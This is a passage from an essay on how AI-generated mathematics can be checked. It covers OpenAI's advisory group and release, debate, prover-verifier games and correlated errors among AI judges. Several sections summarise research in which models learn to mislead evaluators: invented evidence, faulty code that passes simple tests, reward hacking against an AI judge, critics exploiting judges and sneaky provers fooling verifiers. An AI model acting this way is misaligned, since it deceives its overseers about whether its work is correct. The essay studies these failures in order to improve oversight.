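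The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release its results, and it did not undertake to check them. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared the same day, described the group as a guide to the "review and communication" of new results. A hurried reader could easily conclude that nine eminent mathematicians were reviewing the proofs.

Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, answered what he called a torrent of misinformation. Only the nine members take part in the group's discussions, and the institute provides their technical, legal and communications support. Members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whom they consult, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements", which Hairer doesn't list. OpenAI presumably asked for some discretion before showing outsiders unreleased results, but after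 FrontierMath it would help to know exactly what members may not disclose.

Hairer admits that nine people cannot represent all mathematicians, that AI companies may ignore them, and that a company's publicity department may twist whatever they say. He joined anyway, because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about the companies' behaviour if they refused to explain how to improve it. Refusing would also have let OpenAI portray them as out-of-touch luddites. He also thought it would be hypocritical to turn down the first chance to talk to a company after signing the declaration, which demanded that companies address the problems urgently.

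The mathematician Jérôme Buzzi replied under the post that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had cared at all about academic standards. He suggested that mathematicians spend their energy on organising themselves and understanding the new tools. Buzzi may be right about OpenAI's motives, but hired mathematicians would have been more exposed to capture than unpaid ones, and their advice would probably have stayed private. Outsiders can at least see when a company ignores public advice.

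Some of the members have relevant ties. Gowers and Wood had helped to verify and explain OpenAI's unit distance disproof, and Srivastava helps to run First Proof. It would be hard to find nine mathematicians of this standing who knew the subject and had no such connections. The members are also unusually well protected from capture through career incentives, since few of them are likely to need a job at an AI company to advance their careers, but the best evidence about their independence is the advice they gave.

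### The recommendations and OpenAI's release

On 29 September, AGMAI published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). More than 600 people had answered its request for views, and the group reports that a "clear plurality" supported the recommendations, which may be less than half. The group begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. OpenAI was doing this at the time, and a captured group is very unlikely to have begun with that request.

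The rest of the advice is for companies that go ahead anyway. The group says a mathematician who fully understands an AI-assisted paper should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it as usual. The group gives detailed instructions for papers that nobody yet understands. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later and said it had drawn on the group's advice.

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI had done by 10 October | Followed? |
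|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Stated that such tests were important and would continue | No |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Released papers on 372 problems | Yes |
| Search the literature for related ideas and cite them | Promised better citations in future releases | Partly at best |
| Rewrite each proof as a normal mathematical paper | Promised better exposition in future releases | Partly at best |
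| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub and was looking for an alternative | Not yet |
| For each result, publish the model's name, prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the cost | Published prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average for computing | Mostly not |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state what remains | Published complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of results and promised more | Partly |
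| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Published the number of problems attempted, about 4,000 | Partly |
| Fund efforts to understand the results, with existing non-profit bodies deciding how to spend the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow | Promised in part |

OpenAI published only an average for computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. But OpenAI acknowledged that its result on the zeros of the zeta function, the most famous paper in the release, did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing, so the average is probably badly wrong for that paper.

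The number of attempts was more useful. The model had produced full or partial answers to 372 of about 4,000 problems, or about 9 per cent, while OpenAI's earlier announcement had suggested 45 per cent. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, but without the new figure a funder would have been much more optimistic about the model's chances with an open problem.

arXiv's new cap made it unsuitable for so many papers, but OpenAI could have used a general repository such as Zenodo, which gives every deposit a permanent identifier. OpenAI did set rules for revising and citing the papers on GitHub, but it still controls the collection. That matters most when a proof turns out to be wrong, because readers then need a record of the original that the producer cannot remove. GitHub keeps a history of changes, and the company listed its withdrawals openly, so this is a weakness in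 the arrangement rather than a complaint about anything OpenAI has done with it.

OpenAI disclosed more in October than it had in August, possibly because of outside pressure. In August it released solutions to ten problems, with Lean code and a reconstruction of how the model had found each proof. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) considered this a decent level of transparency but noted that OpenAI had published neither its prompts nor the number of problems on which the model had failed. In October it published the number of failures and, for ten results, the prompts. The advisory group may have brought about this change, but so may the thousands of mathematicians who signed the declaration. OpenAI made no comparable concession on the requests that would have reduced its control, to stop the tests and to let an outside body hold the papers.

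The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) was much more critical. In a statement on 7 October, it accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring the central premise of its advice, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The accusation about legitimacy overstates what OpenAI said. The company wrote that the advice had informed the release, but did not claim that the group had approved it. AHM is right that OpenAI disregarded the opening request in the advice, but the same document asks companies to release significant results as soon as possible, so OpenAI followed that part of the advice when it published them.

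Hairer had warned of something like this when he said that companies would put their own gloss on the group's words. The group's judgement stayed its own, so any harm was different from capture. Anybody who reads the group's recommendations can see where OpenAI departed from them, but few people read such documents. Those who only hear that OpenAI consulted nine eminent mathematicians may trust the release more than the nine would want. The group could reduce this risk by publishing its own comparison after each release it has advised on, showing which advice the company took. This would take a few hours.

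The mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) liked the recommendations, including the remark that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. Equal access would also protect intermediaries, because a company can reward a friendly reviewer with an unreleased model only while other people are waiting for it. OpenAI announced in October that it was working towards a responsible release of the model behind the results. It will presumably have a newer model by the time it releases this one, so the protection would last only if equal access kept pace with the company's research.

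### Public money and audit law

Governments could make intermediaries less dependent on the companies they check. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published a few months before the advisory group formed, calls for this. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) traces the declaration to a meeting of about 60 researchers and policymakers at Leiden University in autumn 2025. The participants wanted researchers to disclose their use of AI and journals to referee every paper. They also advised policymakers to reduce the imbalance between universities and companies, for instance with public funding and legal resources.

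Public funding would help most if it paid for checking. Giving universities more computing power makes mathematicians less dependent on favours from AI companies, but somebody still has to pay them to read proofs. At $100 an hour, a modest fund of about $2.9 million would cover the 28,880 hours that reading the October manuscripts might take. It would let existing specialists do this work without a company's help, though it would not create new ones.

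Legal support is a less obvious need. A mathematician who receives a confidentiality agreement from an AI company rarely has a lawyer to read it, while the company has lawyers and has probably used the same agreement many times. Universities could agree on standard terms that always allow a reviewer to disclose who is paying, which parts of the work she read, and whether she has unresolved doubts. Such terms would have allowed Epoch to name OpenAI from the start.

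Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology who spoke to Sloman, thinks commercial interest is already making work on AI proofs more secretive. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but its methods did not appear in a refereed journal until more than a year later. Until then, anyone who wanted to understand the system depended on what the company chose to reveal. A journalist who depends on a company in this way has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

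In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028. They cover the companies that develop the most capable models but not the scientific results those models produce, so an auditor could find that OpenAI had fully complied with the law even if no one had read its proofs.

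The law could still affect scientific outputs indirectly. If the audits create a profession of AI company auditors, some of them will acquire skills and habits suited to checking software or protein designs. But if each company chooses its auditor and can replace one who finds too much, Illinois will have an arrangement similar to the one that produced Gujarat's 7 per cent. The state has until 2028 to consider drawing the auditors at random and paying them from a common fund.

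## Using AI to help more people check

Drawing reviewers at random and paying them from a common fund makes them more independent but does not increase their number. AI systems might increase it by enabling people with less training to judge outputs they could not have produced themselves. Some methods for this leave people with something they can check, while others require them to trust an AI system as a new intermediary.

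### Questions that expose a false claim

Most of these methods are based on the *interactive proof*, which computer scientists introduced in 1985. In it, a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a much weaker *verifier*, who can toss coins and ask questions.

Suppose the prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Each has six points and six links, but the first is a single ring and the second is two separate triangles. Anyone can see the difference at this size, but not when the networks have thousands of points. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a strong enough prover can always tell. If they are the same network with different labels, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the verifier chose,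 and the prover can only guess. If the verifier repeats the test 20 times, a false claim will pass every round with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

A good test of this kind is *complete*, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and *sound*, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one except by rare luck. The verifier in the example never learns how the prover tells the networks apart, and the only specialist they have to trust is whoever showed that the test works. This nearly removes the intermediary, but only for claims that can be stated exactly and that someone has designed a test for, and nobody has such a test for whether a protein is safe for children.

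### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI models argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Suppose the models disagree about the sum of a million numbers. They must then also disagree about the sum of the first half or the second half, and one can challenge the other on that half. After 20 such steps the judge only has to look up one number. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the general result that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

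Real arguments seldom split so neatly, and a debater can make one that is persuasive but too complicated for the judge to assess. In early experiments, debate helped judges who could not see the text the debaters were quoting, but much of the benefit disappeared when judges could see it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. In the debate group, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three short turns each, and the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (guessing would have scored 50). In another group, a single copy argued for one answer, and accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. With roughly 100 people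 in each group, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

Combining several people's verdicts, and giving more weight to the more confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. A foundation that relied on such a panel would still be wrong in about a third of cases, so debate is not yet a substitute for a specialist.

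Judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side's speeches had been rewritten to include jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an opening point meant to influence how readers took the rest. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. But training a model to win debates would favour the rhetoric that sways judges.

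A critic can help more when its objections are easy to test. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that counts right and wrong solutions equally, and the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two.

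Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judge checked less once the critic had spoken and took the critic's word. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but this one makes sense. If the critic supplies an input that makes a program fail, the judge can run the program on it, but if the critic only says that the program looks wrong, the judge is still relying on an intermediary, just a different one.

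A single critique produced most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having the models work together, instead of competing, to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. That would suit a judge who is easily impressed, if the two models do not make the same mistake.

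### Training a model to be checkable

Another approach is to change how the strong model writes. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only to get the right answers to grade-school maths problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). The model got better at the problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually became unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

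The team then tried a training loop with two models:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. A larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role it tries to write wrong ones that the verifier scores highly.
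3. The prover's new solutions go into the training examples for a fresh verifier, and the cycle starts again.

The most effective reward depended on how far a solution scored above the average of the prover's attempts at the same problem. A helpful prover earns 0.8 for a correct solution that scores 0.8 above average, and loses 0.8 for a wrong solution with the same score. A sneaky prover loses 0.8 for the correct solution and earns 0.8 for the wrong one. In either role, a solution that scores below average earns −1, so the prover still has to be convincing.

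Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The contractors, who took no part in the training, found the helpful prover's solutions easier to judge in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's and much more often correct. Kirchner and colleagues also report that sneaky solutions became harder for the contractors to catch, but this finding comes from a pilot study whose design they call potentially flawed.

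Training the 2024 prover to be legible made it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts its accuracy at about 60 per cent, against 80 per cent for the model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoid this *legibility tax* by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their experiment, 56.9 per cent of the rewritten solutions were correct, compared with 57.0 per cent of the originals and 22.3 per cent of the solutions from a single model trained in roughly the 2024 way. But they used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

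The verifier is needed only during training. Afterwards a reader can check the solution herself, so the AI reduces her dependence on an intermediary. But the method is a long way from research mathematics. Training needs an answer key, which open problems do not have, and even a well-written proof in algebraic geometry is legible only to people who know algebraic geometry. The method might enlarge a field's pool of readers from five to fifty by helping mathematicians from neighbouring areas follow its proofs, which would be a considerable achievement.

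### Models that learn to mislead their evaluators

A model rewarded for convincing a judge may learn to be convincing without being right. The best-known evidence is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to rate highly. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long story and ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators approved wrong answers about stories 24 percentage points more often and wrong programs 18 points more often. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

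Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found what they consider major bugs in the training. The training code had cut most of the stories so short that the model could not have known the answer, so it could learn little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They did not repeat the tests on people. The original team replied that real evaluators often lack information too.

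The study is therefore evidence of what can happen when the reward does not depend on the truth, but poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. Such a reward is realistic for outputs that only experts can check, because an evaluator who cannot follow a proof can only reward how it reads. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a different setting. After RLHF, the share of answers that received top marks rose by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements all became more common.

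A cleaner demonstration uses an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style maths problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. They knew the correct answers but did not use them for the rewards. The judge's approvals kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell, so someone who could see only the approvals would have thought the training was going well.

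Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.6 per cent without the critic to 74.7 per cent with it, compared with 77.3 per cent when the model trained on the true answers. But accuracy no longer fell after its peak, which matters because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop the training.

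The critic could mislead the judge as well. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the team limited it to 150 words or fewer. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless somebody restricts it, and a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues produced a critic that did so. But a 150-word limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining some real errors. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right. Judging a proof is harder, because a proof can reach a true conclusion by invalid steps.

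### When one model checks another

People often ask a second AI model to check the first one's work. If both come from the same family, they are especially likely to make the same errors. When a model misapplies a theorem because it learned the theorem wrongly, a copy checking its work will have learned the same wrong version and will pass the step.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models share mistakes. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. A model used as a judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

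Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert the correlation between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges. With *n* judges and an average correlation *ρ*, the number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The next table shows how well several panels picked the better answer in each of the same 400 pairs.

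| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five smaller open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| The six leading models above | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Those six and the five open models, one prompt each | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

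The most accurate panel, made up of three leading models from three companies, also had the most strongly correlated errors. Two independent judges that each err on 8 per cent of pairs should both err on about 0.6 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the figure rises to nearly 5 per cent. The three models are good judges, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two equally accurate independent judges.

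Other studies also found that panels of judges add less than their size suggests. The nine-judge panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three scored 89.61 per cent, while the best single judge scored 89.55 per cent at a third of the cost.

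Discussion between AI judges can make their answers worse. Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to start from a true belief and others from a false one. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority adopted the right one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. Mixing models therefore helps, although it does not make the models independent.

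In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes a sensible way to use such panels. He gives a promising AI argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it and then reads the argument critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he does not count their agreement as independent confirmation.

His practice works because an objection usually gives the reader something to check. If the objection is that a cited paper doesn't contain the theorem attributed to it, a librarian could confirm that. If it is a number for which a formula fails, anyone with a calculator can test it. A report of "I found no errors" gives the reader nothing to check, however many models produce it. An AI system can make its approval checkable by translating the proof into Lean, so that software checks the proof and people only have to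 confirm that the formal statement is the right one and that the tools are reliable.

### Explanations of proofs nobody has read

AI systems can also explain their proofs to people who would never get through them. This helps if the explanation is itself a shorter and clearer proof, which a competent reader can check without reading the original. A reader who gets only a summary, in which an estimate "follows from careful analysis", learns what the proof is supposed to do but must trust the model about whether it succeeds.

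*Even more on AI and math* is a theoretical computer scientist's account of trying to check an AI's solution to an open problem he had posed in 2015. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had found the solution in about an hour, and a colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, sent it to him. The proof was more than seven pages long and looked well written, but he could not see the intuition behind it or keep all its notation in his head, although the problem was in his own field. He and O'Donnell asked the AI to look for faults, and it found none. He decided it would be easier to prove the result himself, and did so in two pages, with a slightly stronger conclusion.

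He suspects that the original proof is correct, mostly because the AI kept failing to find faults in it. He did not want to rely on the AI's judgment alone, so he wrote his own proof that other specialists can read. This took so long that he fell behind on other work, and he doubts that there are enough people to do the same for every AI proof.

A clear explanation can make readers more confident without making their judgments more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record an AI agent gives of its work when it looks up answers on the web. The new version set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier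 round, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Each study had only 12 participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Idrissi worries about the same thing in mathematics. In his experience, an AI model can surround one serious mistake, such as an extra assumption introduced halfway, with a lot of sensible mathematics, and the polish makes the mistake harder to notice. As in interactive proofs, a reader can ask the model questions whose answers she can check, such as where the argument uses each assumption or what it gives in a case small enough to work out by hand. A bad answer may save her a month of work on a flawed proof, though good answers do not prove the theorem.

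### AI reviewers and who answers for them

The case for AI reviewers is strongest where the alternative is no review. An AI reviewer could read all of OpenAI's October manuscripts overnight, including those in fields with hardly any qualified readers. AI models have already found problems in a 940-page proof written by humans within hours of its release. A tired human referee who reads only every tenth page may not be a better safeguard.

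The reliability of AI reviewers is also easier to measure than that of human reviewers. A journal can have a model check 1,000 proofs, each with one planted error, which is too many to ask of a human referee. If the model misses 50 of the errors, its miss rate is about 5 per cent, or higher if natural errors are harder to spot than planted ones. The journal would have to keep the model private, or a producer could revise a flawed proof until the model accepted it.

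However, Idrissi points out that a system may perform differently after an update or on a new subject than it did when it was measured, and that people will know it is still reliable only if they keep auditing it. Those audits need specialists, so AI reviewers reduce the demand for human experts but don't eliminate it.

A more basic objection is that nobody is accountable for an AI reviewer's judgement. A referee who approves a false theorem has to explain herself to the editor and may lose some of her colleagues' respect. A model has no career to lose, and any explanation it gives afterwards also has to be checked. An editor can sign the model's report, but if he has not read the proof, his signature gives the public someone to blame and no further evidence that the proof is correct.

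Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, argue that when AI systems evaluate themselves or each other, they measure their own internal states and have no outside standard of truth. They propose recording each claim with its evidence, its limits and the name of anyone who has validated it. A reader of a long proof could see from such a record that a named specialist had checked the third chapter and that only a model had read the fourth. The specialist would be accountable for the third chapter, and a funder could decide whether to pay someone to read the fourth.

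For the parts that only a model has read, the institution that chose the model could answer for its error rate, much as a hospital laboratory answers for a machine's accuracy without inspecting every blood cell. The institution would have to publish the rate, retest it after each update and admit when it was wrong. This is weaker than having a person who understands the proof and will defend it. But unlike an editor who signs an unread report, the institution would be answering for something it can know.
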